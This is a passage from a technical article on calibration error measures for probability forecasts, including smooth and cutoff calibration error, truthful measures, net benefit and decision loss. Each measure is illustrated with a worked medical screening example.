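where e is 2.718 and σ² measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. (It is the least that any part of the population of size γ or more contributes to the average outcome variance.) If c and δ are small compared with σ², the model must usually give most people one of a limited set of scores. Logistic regression, Platt scaling and most neural networks don't do this.

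The theorem also implies that no general test of calibration error exists. With such a test, an analyst could train any model on half the data, test it on the other half, and use a constant prediction instead if the model failed. That procedure would guarantee a low calibration error even for models with continuous scores, which the theorem shows is impossible.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* gives a related result for the squared error. If a model's scores can take every value near some number s, then for any estimator there is a population in which the estimator's average is wrong by at least about s(1 − s)/2. For s = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

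These are worst cases. Few people would expect the risk of disease to jump sharply between scores of 0.3000001 and 0.3000002. If the true frequency changes smoothly with the score, binned estimates converge to the right value. The theorem also doesn't affect the screening model, because it has only three scores. For a continuous score, however, a claim that the true calibration error is low always depends on a smoothness assumption that we cannot fully check from the data.

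### Smooth calibration error

Gopalan and Hu fit most of the alternatives into one formula. Give each score p a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and compute

E[w(f(X)) × (Y − f(X))].

The measure is the largest absolute value that any allowed set of weights can produce. If all weights are allowed, the largest value comes from a weight of 1 wherever the predicted probability is too low and −1 wherever it is too high, and it equals the true calibration error. These weights can switch between 1 and −1 from one score to the next, which causes both of the problems above.

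Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster introduced in 2008, allows only weights that change gradually, so w(p) and w(q) may differ by at most |p − q|. In the example with scores of 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, the two weights can differ by at most 2ε, so the error is less than ε. The best weights can be found by solving a linear program. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, notes that estimating the measure to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, regardless of how many distinct scores there are.

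In the screening example, group A has ten more events than predicted and group B has twelve fewer. Their scores are 0.04 apart, so their weights can differ by at most 0.04. The largest error comes from weights of −1 for B and −0.96 for A, which give 12 − 9.6 = 2.4 events, or an error of 0.0024, hardly more than the 0.002 from comparing the totals.

The smooth measure treats 0.01 and 0.05 as almost the same prediction, although the clinic's threshold of 0.025 lies between them. This is a serious weakness for rare outcomes, where most of the scores that matter are close together. The measure's guarantees for decisions are correspondingly weak. According to Gopalan and Hu, the guarantees apply to people who change their behaviour gradually or randomise, and even then an error of ε may allow a loss on the order of √ε.

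Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give a simple approximation to the smooth calibration error in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. They split the scores at a random point between 0 and 1, add the absolute differences between predicted and observed events on the two sides, and average over all possible split points. In the screening example, a split between 0.01 and 0.05 has a probability of 0.04 and gives a total difference of 22 events, while any other split gives 2. The average is 2.8 events, or 0.0028. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that the measure is always between two thirds of the smooth calibration error and six times it.

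### Distance from calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed in 2023 to measure how far a model's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model g:

inf E|g(X) − f(X)|, over all calibrated g.

In the example with scores of 0.5 ± ε, the nearest calibrated model predicts 0.5 for everyone, so the distance is ε. Changing a model's predictions by ε on average changes the distance by at most ε.

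The distance to the nearest calibrated model depends on what else is known about the patients, even if every score and outcome stays the same. In the screening example, suppose we know only each patient's group. The nearest calibrated model then predicts the joint rate of 23/900 for both A and B and keeps the original prediction for C, which puts it 0.018 away from the original model. If the records also let us identify ten of the sick patients in group A, we could move those ten into group B and adjust both groups' predictions slightly to match their new rates. The resulting model would be calibrated and only about 0.003 away from the original.

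*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes how theorists bound the true distance from calibration with a lower and an upper distance, the smallest and largest values compatible with the scores and outcomes. The two can differ by as much as a quadratic factor (0.01 and 0.1, for example), and no estimator that uses only scores and outcomes can determine the true distance more precisely. Smooth calibration error is essentially the best available approximation, up to constant factors.

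Qiao's results show that the number of cases needed to estimate distance from calibration grows at least with the square root of the number of different kinds of case, even with access to each case's features. Computing the distance exactly is NP-hard even when every probability is known, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. Avoiding overestimates is easier, because about 1/ε³ cases are enough however many kinds there are. Rossellini and colleagues state that the distance can be estimated with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Qiao's lower bound shows that this is too optimistic for the distance itself, so their claim is best read as applying to the version of smooth calibration error that their simulation computes as a stand-in.

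### Cutoff calibration error and cumulative differences

Rossellini and colleagues' proposal, cutoff calibration error, keeps the sharp boundaries that decisions need but limits how many there can be. It looks at all cases whose scores fall in some interval I and takes the worst interval:

sup |E[(Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) ∈ I}]|.

The evaluator can find the largest error over all intervals without checking each one, by sorting the cases by score and keeping a running total of observed minus predicted events. The error in any interval is the change in this total from one end to the other, so the largest error is the total's highest point minus its lowest.

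| Patients included | Observed minus predicted events | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 |
| Group A | +10 | +10 |
| Group B | −12 | −2 |
| Group C | 0 | −2 |

The total falls from +10 to −2 across group B, so the cutoff calibration error is 12/1,000 = 0.012. ACE is higher, at 0.022, because it adds A's error to B's. Cutoff error counts only the worst interval, and an interval that contains both groups has a net error of only two events.

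In 2022, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had already proposed measures based on the same running total. They plot the total as a line that rises where the model predicts too few events, falls where it predicts too many, and stays flat where it is calibrated. One of their measures is the line's greatest distance from zero, which is 0.010 here. Another is the range from its lowest to its highest point, which equals the cutoff error computed from a sample.

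Neither method requires choosing a number of bins, but the software must add all patients with the same score to the total together. If it instead added the sick patients in each group first, the total would rise to +22.75 partway through group C, and the measured error would double to 0.025.

Cutoff error limits how much people who act above a threshold can lose by trusting the scores, at least compared with other rules that never reverse the order of the scores. Unlike the true calibration error, it can also be estimated for any population. Rossellini and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases is within

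(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n

of the true value. At 95% confidence the numerator is 22.4, so with 10,000 cases the margin is about 0.22. That is too loose to use, since it is 18 times the error in the screening example. A margin of 0.02 would take about 1.3 million cases.

The actual sampling noise is much smaller. For a calibrated model with evenly spread scores, the measured cutoff error from 10,000 cases would average about 0.0065. The theorem shows that the measure can be estimated, but an evaluator should estimate the noise floor by simulating a calibrated model, as for ACE. For the 1,000 screening patients, the floor is about 0.007, and roughly one simulated draw in eight would reach 0.012. The two-bin version of ACE gave much stronger evidence of miscalibration because it combined the errors of both groups.

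Cutoff error can miss errors that change direction quickly along the probability scale. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* describes a model whose predictions switch between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high every 2% of cases. Its true calibration error is 0.2, but no interval has a net error of more than 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004. Cutoff error can also be low when predictions for a small group are badly wrong. For example, a cutoff error of 0.012 is compatible with an average gap of 0.12 among a tenth of the patients.

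Recalibration methods also differ in their guarantees on this measure. Rossellini and colleagues prove that with isotonic regression, cutoff error shrinks like 1/√n in any population, although with a similarly loose constant. They also show that Platt scaling has no such guarantee, by constructing a case with four distinct scores in which it leaves the model miscalibrated even with unlimited data, because no logistic curve passes through all four true frequencies.

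### Isotonic reliability diagrams

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed in 2021 to let the data choose the bins of a reliability diagram. Their method is called CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and PAV-based". PAV is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, the usual way to fit isotonic regression:

1. Sort the cases and give each distinct score its own bin.
2. Wherever the observed rate falls from one bin to the next, merge the two bins.
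3. Repeat until the rates never fall.

In the screening example, this merges groups A and B at 0.026 and leaves group C at 0.55. The diagram shows a flat line at 0.026 between scores of 0.01 and 0.05. The line starts above the diagonal and ends below it because the model's predictions are too low for A and too high for B. A diagram with ten equal-width bins would show A and B as a single point near the diagonal.

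CORP also produces a number, the Brier score of the original predictions minus that of the isotonic fit. In the example this is 0.04770 − 0.04716 = 0.00054, close to the reliability term of 0.00056 in Murphy's decomposition. The difference can't be negative, because the isotonic fit has the lowest Brier score of all non-decreasing functions of the predictions, including the one that leaves them unchanged.

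Like the monotone sweep, the method assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, so the diagram can't show that the model ranks A and B in the wrong order. The method also fits noise. If every patient had a different score, everyone below the lowest-scoring sick patient would get a fitted frequency of 0. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore show some miscalibration, so readers need bands from simulated outcomes to judge the curve. CORP is also still discontinuous, because the fit depends only on the order of the scores. When the predictions change from 0.5 to 0.5 ± ε, the fitted frequencies jump from 0.5 to 0 and 1.

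### Comparing neighbours

The 2026 ranking approach avoids averaging within bins. Suppose two people have the same score, and the true frequency at that score differs from it by r. Each person's outcome minus the score equals r on average. If the outcomes are independent, the product of the two differences averages r², with no contribution from noise. (Squaring one person's difference would include the noise in that person's outcome.)

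With continuous scores hardly anyone shares a score, so the method uses neighbours in the sorted list. Write d_i for the outcome minus the score of the i-th person. The estimate is

(1/n) × (d_1d_2 + d_2d_3 + … + d_(n−1)d_n).

The estimate's expected value is never above the average squared gap, and it falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount by which the gap moves up and down along the scale. For the model whose predictions switch between 0.2 too low and 0.2 too high, the average squared gap is 0.04 and V is at most 20, so with 10,000 cases the expected estimate is at least 0.0379. Ten bins can capture at most 0.016 of the 0.04, wherever their edges lie.

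In simulations, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* found that its estimate was consistently closer to the true value than binned estimates were. The method also did better for four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and badly for the other two. However, the binned estimates used for comparison were not corrected for bias, although such corrections exist. The reference value for the reviews was itself a corrected binned estimate from 50,000 cases.

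The method is also very noisy for small errors. In the screening example, the average squared gap is 0.00056. With tied patients in random order, the estimate averages 0.00026, and its square root of 0.016 matches the debiased estimate with one bin per group. But for a calibrated model with these scores, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.0027, about five times the average squared gap in the example, so a single ordering could easily give a negative estimate. The clinic would need about 60,000 patients for an even chance of detecting the miscalibration at the usual 5% level. The ranking approach suits irregular errors in large datasets better than modest errors over wide ranges of scores, which a few large bins can detect with far less data.

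### Whether a measure rewards honest forecasts

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities should get the best expected result by reporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) formalized this requirement as truthfulness, and most calibration measures do not meet it.

Suppose 1,000 people have true risks spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten equal-width bins, a forecaster who reports those risks has an average ECE of about 0.03, all of it due to noise. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for everyone puts all 1,000 people in one bin and gets about 0.013. Hartline and colleagues prove that, whatever the outcomes, replacing all the predictions with their average never increases ECE, smooth calibration error or distance from calibration.

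Even an honest team will tend to choose coarser predictions if it trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest ECE.

Equal-mass bins remove this reward. If the software splits tied cases at random, the constant forecast of 0.5 has its usual noise floor of 0.040, which is worse than the honest forecast's. But because ACE uses absolute gaps, it can still favor a model that predicts zero risk for a rare event. In a bin of 100 patients who each have a true risk of 0.005, there is a 61% chance that none has an event. The average gap is 0.006 if the model predicts 0.005, but only 0.005 if it predicts 0.

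Hartline and colleagues prove that squaring the gaps makes calibration error with equal-mass bins truthful, if ties are broken at random. When outcomes are independent, noise adds, on average, the sum of p(1 − p) over the people in a bin to the squared difference between predicted and observed events in that bin. The total over all bins is the same however the forecaster's scores group people, so the forecaster can lower the expected error only by reducing the bias. This is a better argument for squared gaps than any from Nixon and colleagues' experiments.

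Their preferred measure, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), uses the random split described above but squares the difference on each side. It is truthful and continuous, and it does not require choosing bins. Because it is closely related to smooth calibration error, it is also insensitive to errors between nearby scores.

In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the squared measure to several classes. They compared versions of one small image network trained on different subsets of CIFAR-100. When they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the usual top-class error but stayed much the same under the truthful measures. They also show that measuring only the top class needs a small correction term, because otherwise changing which class a model ranks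 first can improve its score.

All these proofs assume that the forecaster makes every prediction before seeing any outcomes. A forecaster who predicts daily and sees each outcome before the next prediction can appear better calibrated by misreporting probabilities. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening each day in the first third of the period, never happens in the second third and always happens in the last. Suppose each third lasts 100 days and the event happens on 55 of the first 100. An honest forecaster says 0.5 on each of those 100 days and has a calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 on ten of the days when the event is certain not to happen. The event then happens on 55 of the 110 days with a forecast of 0.5, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated.

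Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can completely prevent forecasters from gaining by misreporting their beliefs if it also gives calibrated forecasts an error that shrinks to zero and miscalibrated forecasts an error that does not. They also construct measures for which the possible gain from misreporting becomes extremely small as the number of forecasts grows. Encouraging honesty can also conflict with supporting good decisions. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that subsampled smooth calibration error, an approximately truthful measure for daily forecasts, can't guarantee good decisions.

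### The measures compared

For the screening clinic, cutoff error is the most useful addition to ACE because it needs no bins and accounts for the clinic's threshold. The table shows the square roots of the values for CORP and the ranking approach, to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Measure | Screening example | Continuous | Estimable | Tied to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True calibration error | 0.022 | No | Only with few distinct scores or a smoothness assumption | Yes |
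| ACE, ten bins | 0.022 | No | Yes, as a binned value, if the bins are large | Only if errors don't cancel within bins |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0024 | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Distance from calibration | 0.018 if only the groups are known | Yes | Only roughly | No |
| Cutoff error (cumulative range) | 0.012 | No | Yes | Yes, for thresholds |
| CORP miscalibration | 0.023 | No | If the true frequency never falls as the score rises | Under the same assumption |
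| Ranking approach | 0.016 | No | Yes, but small errors need much data | If the gap changes little between neighbouring scores |

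## Turning calibration error into the cost of decisions

The screening clinic can measure its model's mistakes using the same costs that set its treatment threshold. A false alarm costs 1 and a missed event costs 39, so treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 0.025. The table gives the total cost of five policies for the 1,000 patients, assuming the observed rates are the true ones.

| Policy | Events missed | False alarms | Cost |
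|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 78 | 0 | 3,042 |
| Follow the model (treat B and C) | 15 | 437 | 1,022 |
| Treat only C | 23 | 45 | 942 |
| Treat everyone | 0 | 922 | 922 |
| Treat A and C, as the observed rates advise | 8 | 530 | 842 |

Following the model costs 100 more than treating everyone, which requires no model. Yet the model has an ECE of 0.002 with ten bins, an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.93 at a cut-off of 0.5, and an evaluator who had only those three numbers would probably have recommended it.

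Both miscalibrated groups contribute to the loss. Leaving group A untreated costs 15 × 39 = 585, which is 100 more than the 485 in false alarms from treating it. Treating group B costs 392 in false alarms, which is 80 more than the 8 × 39 = 312 cost of leaving it untreated. Together, these avoidable costs account for the difference between 1,022 and 842.

The clinic could not detect the problem from the predictions alone. If they were right, following the model would cost 620 and treating everyone would cost 920, so the model would save the clinic 300.

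### Net benefit and the decision curve

Medical papers usually report such comparisons as net benefit. For N patients and a decision threshold t,

NB(t) = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding an event, which is 1/39 at a threshold of 0.025. The model's net benefit is therefore

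63/1,000 − (437/1,000)/39 = 0.052.

Treating everyone gives 0.054, treating A and C gives 0.056, and treating no one gives 0. These values are in events found per patient. The gap of 0.0046 between the model and the best use of its scores is equivalent to finding 4.6 more events per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

Policies with lower costs have higher net benefit. Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit equals the prevalence minus (expected loss)/(1 − t) when a false alarm has a loss of t and a missed event has a loss of 1 − t. In the example, net benefit is 0.078 minus (total cost)/39,000.

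A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Here are four points on the screening model's curve, along with the highest net benefit anyone could get from its scores.

| Threshold | Model | Treat everyone | Best use of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
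| 0.1 | 0.050 | −0.024 | 0.050 |

The model does worse than treating everyone at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.03, and better above 0.03. Hoessly gives a formula that explains why. If s is the share of patients the model selects for treatment and r is the event rate among the others, the model's advantage over treating everyone is

(1 − s)/(1 − t) × (t − r).

In the example this is (0.5/0.975) × (0.025 − 0.03) = −0.0026.

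The model's net benefit rises from 0.045 at a threshold of 0.04 to 0.050 at 0.1. The net benefit of any fixed policy can only fall as the threshold rises, because false alarms count for more, so this rise means that the policy at the lower threshold was wrong. Treating only group C, the policy based on the model's predictions at 0.1, would have been better at 0.04 too.

*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) describes a model that detects a heart-valve defect on ultrasound. At thresholds below about 0.23, the model had a slightly lower net benefit than treating everyone. The study links this to the high prevalence of the defect among its patients, but prevalence can't be the whole explanation. By Hoessly's formula, the defect rate among patients who scored below each of those thresholds must have been higher than the threshold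 itself. If the scores were calibrated, that would happen only by chance.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, which plot expected loss instead of benefit. One line shows the loss with the best possible cut-off, and another, the Brier curve, shows the loss when people take the scores as true probabilities. The distance between the lines is the extra loss from miscalibration, at least among policies that treat everyone above some cut-off.

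### Objections to net benefit

Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to real harms. A decision curve helps because readers can look up their own threshold, but they can't use the curve to choose it. In the example, a clinician with a threshold of 0.035 would prefer the model to treating everyone, but one with a threshold of 0.025 would not.

Net benefit also combines missed events and false alarms in one number. At a threshold of 0.025, finding one more event while raising 39 more false alarms leaves net benefit unchanged. Someone who accepts the threshold should be indifferent between the two results, but a clinic that is short of staff may not be, so it needs to see both counts.

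*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) criticizes the scale of net benefit. A perfect classifier has a net benefit equal to the prevalence instead of 1, so it would score 0.078 in the screening example and half that in a region where the disease was half as common. This is a good reason not to compare net benefits between hospitals, but policies can still be compared on the same patients, because the prevalence is the same for every policy.

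Some evaluators would prefer a measure that covers more than one threshold. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score is inadequate when only a narrow range of thresholds matters, and that net benefit at fixed thresholds is better. Flores and colleagues reply that the Brier score is itself a weighted average of rescaled net benefits over all thresholds. An evaluator can therefore average these net benefits over only the relevant range, such as 5% to 20%. This seems a sensible compromise when clinicians disagree about the threshold.

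Sampling noise is a more serious problem for the screening clinic. The two policies, following the model and treating everyone, differ only in group A, where they break even at 0.025 × 500 = 12.5 events, and the clinic observed 15. If the group's true risk were 0.025, more than a quarter of samples would contain at least 15 events. The data are therefore strong evidence that the model is miscalibrated, as the two-bin test showed, but only weak evidence that treating everyone would be better. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty in net benefit, for example with bootstrap bands.

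### How much miscalibration can cost

Rossellini and colleagues scale losses so that a false alarm has a loss of t and a missed event has a loss of 1 − t. On this scale, the screening clinic's avoidable loss is 180/40,000 = 0.0045 per patient. They prove that, at any threshold, the avoidable loss from trusting the predictions is at most the true calibration error, which is 0.022 here.

To prove this, suppose a group of patients has predicted probability p and true rate q. Treating a patient costs t(1 − q) on average and not treating costs (1 − t)q, so the wrong choice costs |q − t| more than the right one. The prediction leads to the wrong choice only if t lies between p and q, in which case |q − t| is at most |q − p|. Averaging over all patients gives the result.

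In group A, the prediction is off by 0.02, but the true rate is only 0.005 above the threshold. In group B, the prediction is off by 0.03, and the true rate is only 0.005 below the threshold. The loss is therefore

0.5 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.0045.

A different threshold could increase this model's loss, but the loss would always stay below the bound. The error in group A causes the most loss at a threshold just above 0.01, and the error in group B causes the most at 0.05, so no single threshold maximizes both. The worst case is a threshold of 0.05, where treating group B loses 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012.

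The bound compares the clinic with someone who makes the best possible use of the scores, even if that means treating patients who score 0.01 and not those who score 0.05. Rossellini and colleagues consider this standard unrealistic, pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. If the clinic must treat everyone above some cut-off, its best option is to treat all the patients, and its avoidable loss is only 100/40,000 = 0.0025. This smaller loss is at most twice the cutoff calibration error, but for this model that bound is 0.024, which is no tighter than the other one.

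They also ran 100 simulations in which a logistic model, fitted to 500 cases, had the wrong shape to varying degrees. At a threshold of 0.35, models with a low true calibration error or a low cutoff error had small avoidable losses, but distance from calibration was a poor guide to those losses.

### Calibration decision loss

A weather service or a company that sells a risk score doesn't know its users' thresholds. For such cases, Hu and Wu (2024) propose the calibration decision loss (CDL) in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. For a single decision problem, they measure how much the average payoff would improve if the decision-maker replaced each prediction with how often the outcome actually occurred among cases with that prediction. The CDL is the largest such improvement over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

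The limit on payoffs only fixes the unit. For thresholds up to 0.5, the unit is the same as for net benefit, so the screening clinic's loss at a threshold of 0.025 is the gap of 0.0046 we found above. The model's CDL is about 0.0126, which is the loss for a decision-maker with a threshold of 0.05.

If E is the true calibration error, then

E² ≤ CDL ≤ 2E.

For the screening model, these limits are about 0.0005 and 0.044. Gopalan and Hu prove the lower limit with a decision-maker who must state a probability and whose loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The loss from miscalibration is then the average squared gap, which is at least E².

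They also give two examples that show why the limits are so far apart. Suppose the true calibration error is 0.02 in both.

- A model predicts 0.5 for everyone, but the event happens 52% of the time. Someone who earns 1 for a correct guess and breaks the tie by guessing "no event" is right 48% of the time. Knowing the true rate would raise this to 52%, so the loss is 0.04, or 2E.
- A model's scores are spread evenly from 0.02 to 1, and each is 0.02 too high. At any threshold, only the few cases with scores just above it receive the wrong action, and their true rates are just below it. The loss is at most about 0.0004, or E².

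The same calibration error can therefore be a hundred times as costly in one population as in another, even for the decision-maker with the worst threshold. The cost depends on how many cases lie close to a single threshold.

A particular decision-maker may lose nothing from miscalibration. In Hu and Wu's example, half the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain and the other half give 60%. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of the days with a 60% forecast, so the calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any decision. With a threshold of 30%, they would lose by carrying an umbrella on days when the true chance is 20%. A clinic that used the screening model with a threshold of 0.1 would treat only group C and lose nothing.

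A clinic that knows its threshold should therefore calculate its own loss. The CDL has to cover decision-makers whose thresholds are unknown, so it overstates the loss for most of them. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies a milder version, which compares the decision-maker's results only with those from a chosen class of corrections to the scores. The upper limit of 2E still holds for this version.

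### Acting on binned predictions

No one can reliably estimate the CDL for every population, for the same reason that no one can do so for the true calibration error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the decision-maker round the predictions before acting, which leaves only a limited number of scores. An evaluator can then estimate the calibration error of the rounded predictions, and the loss is at most twice that error.

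The screening model's ECE of 0.002 was a fair measure of its binned predictions, but the clinic was acting on the original ones. Suppose the clinic replaced every prediction with the average in its equal-width bin. Groups A and B would both receive 25/900 = 0.028, which is above the threshold, so the clinic would treat everyone and its cost would fall from 1,022 to 922. Treatment is the right decision for patients who share that score, because their joint event rate of 0.0256 is also above the threshold. But binning erases the difference between A and B, so the clinic could not achieve the best cost of 842.

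Apart from sampling noise, ACE gives the same protection to people who act on the averages of its equal-mass bins, but not to people who act on the raw scores.

Bairaktari and colleagues go further with a measure called soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL). It randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a point on a grid, keeping the prediction's average value the same, and chooses the grid to balance rounding error against calibration error. A decision-maker who rounds this way loses at most four times the SCDL. With a sample of size n, the error in estimating SCDL shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, compared with 1/n^(1/3) for ordinary binning.

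The guarantee is loose in practice. The screening model's SCDL is 0.0078, which guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.031, nearly seven times the clinic's actual loss. SCDL may be more useful for comparing models. In simulations where the best correction reversed the order of some scores, SCDL still tracked the loss, while cutoff error did not.

### Cost-aware recalibration

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* builds unequal costs into the calibration error. Its expected calibration cost (ECC) multiplies the gap in each bin by one weight if the prediction is too high and by another if it is too low. In the paper's cancer detection example, underprediction counts five times as much as overprediction, so the ECC is 0.1275, compared with an ECE of 0.0675.

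The paper tests three ways of reducing this cost. Two are versions of temperature scaling and Platt scaling that search for the parameters with the lowest ECC. The third, MetaCal, works as follows:

1. Train 100 classifiers on random resamples of the training data, so that each training case has 100 predicted probabilities.
2. Take a high value from each case's list. With weights of 5 and 1, it is the 84th from the bottom.
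3. Train a new model to predict these values.

The tests used five public datasets, ten bins and 100 random splits. The table shows the average ECC for random forests with weights of 5 and 1.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Isotonic | Platt | Cost-aware Platt | MetaCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Fetal heart rate | 0.116 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
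| Customer churn | 0.107 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| Credit default | 0.060 | 0.269 | 0.080 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| Bank marketing | 0.124 | 0.317 | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.033 |

Cost-aware Platt scaling beat the ordinary version on all five datasets. MetaCal did well on four but doubled the cost on credit default. With single decision trees, MetaCal did better than no recalibration on every dataset, while cost-aware Platt scaling did so on only two. The weights hardly mattered on a set of film reviews, where the result was 0.033 with cost-aware Platt scaling and 0.034 with the ordinary version.

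With decision trees, isotonic regression was worse than no recalibration on all five datasets, and on credit default it raised the ECC from 0.010 to 0.450. The paper concludes that ignoring unequal costs can be counterproductive, but perfectly calibrated predictions have an ECC of zero whatever the weights are. Since the weights multiply each gap by at most five, an ECC of 0.450 requires an ordinary calibration error of at least 0.09. Isotonic regression must therefore have calibrated this model badly, which is hard to reconcile with its better record in larger comparisons. The Platt scaling benchmark was also weak, because it used the best of 200 random settings, all with a positive offset, instead of fitting a logistic curve in the usual way.

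The ECC formula ignores the decision threshold, so a low ECC does not guarantee low decision costs. With weights of 39 and 1, the screening model's ECC is 0.402, and 97% of it comes from group A. But group A accounts for 100 of the clinic's 180 in avoidable costs, and group B for the other 80. The paper stresses that its weights may differ from the costs of false alarms and missed events, and it leaves the effect on class decisions to future research.

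Using MetaCal also risks counting the same cost twice, because it is designed to predict too high when underprediction is worse. Suppose a patient's risk is probably about 0.015 but could be as high as 0.03. If the treatment threshold is 0.025, a cautious prediction of 0.03 would lead to treatment, although the threshold already accounts for the harm of a missed event. Someone who derives the threshold from costs should use ordinary calibrated probabilities. Cost-aware probabilities make more sense when people read the number itself and react worse to false reassurance than to false alarm.

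### What an evaluation should state

Hoessly notes that newer reporting guidelines for clinical prediction models, such as TRIPOD+AI, recommend or at least mention decision curves. An evaluation of the screening model should state:

- the decision, the costs and the resulting threshold, here 0.025 because a missed event is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable;
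- the AUC, here 0.814, and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate if the clinic can tolerate only a few false alarms;
- ACE with its settings and noise floor, here 0.022 against a floor of 0.009, for the predicted probability of disease, with absolute gaps, no cut-off for small probabilities and one bin per score;
- a reliability diagram with the number of patients at each point, which would show group A above the diagonal and group B below it;
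- the calibration error in each important subgroup, with the subgroup's size and its own noise floor;
- net benefit at the threshold and across the reasonable range, here 0.052 at 0.025 compared with 0.054 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one, with an interval for each difference and the counts behind the model's figure (63 events found and 437 false alarms).
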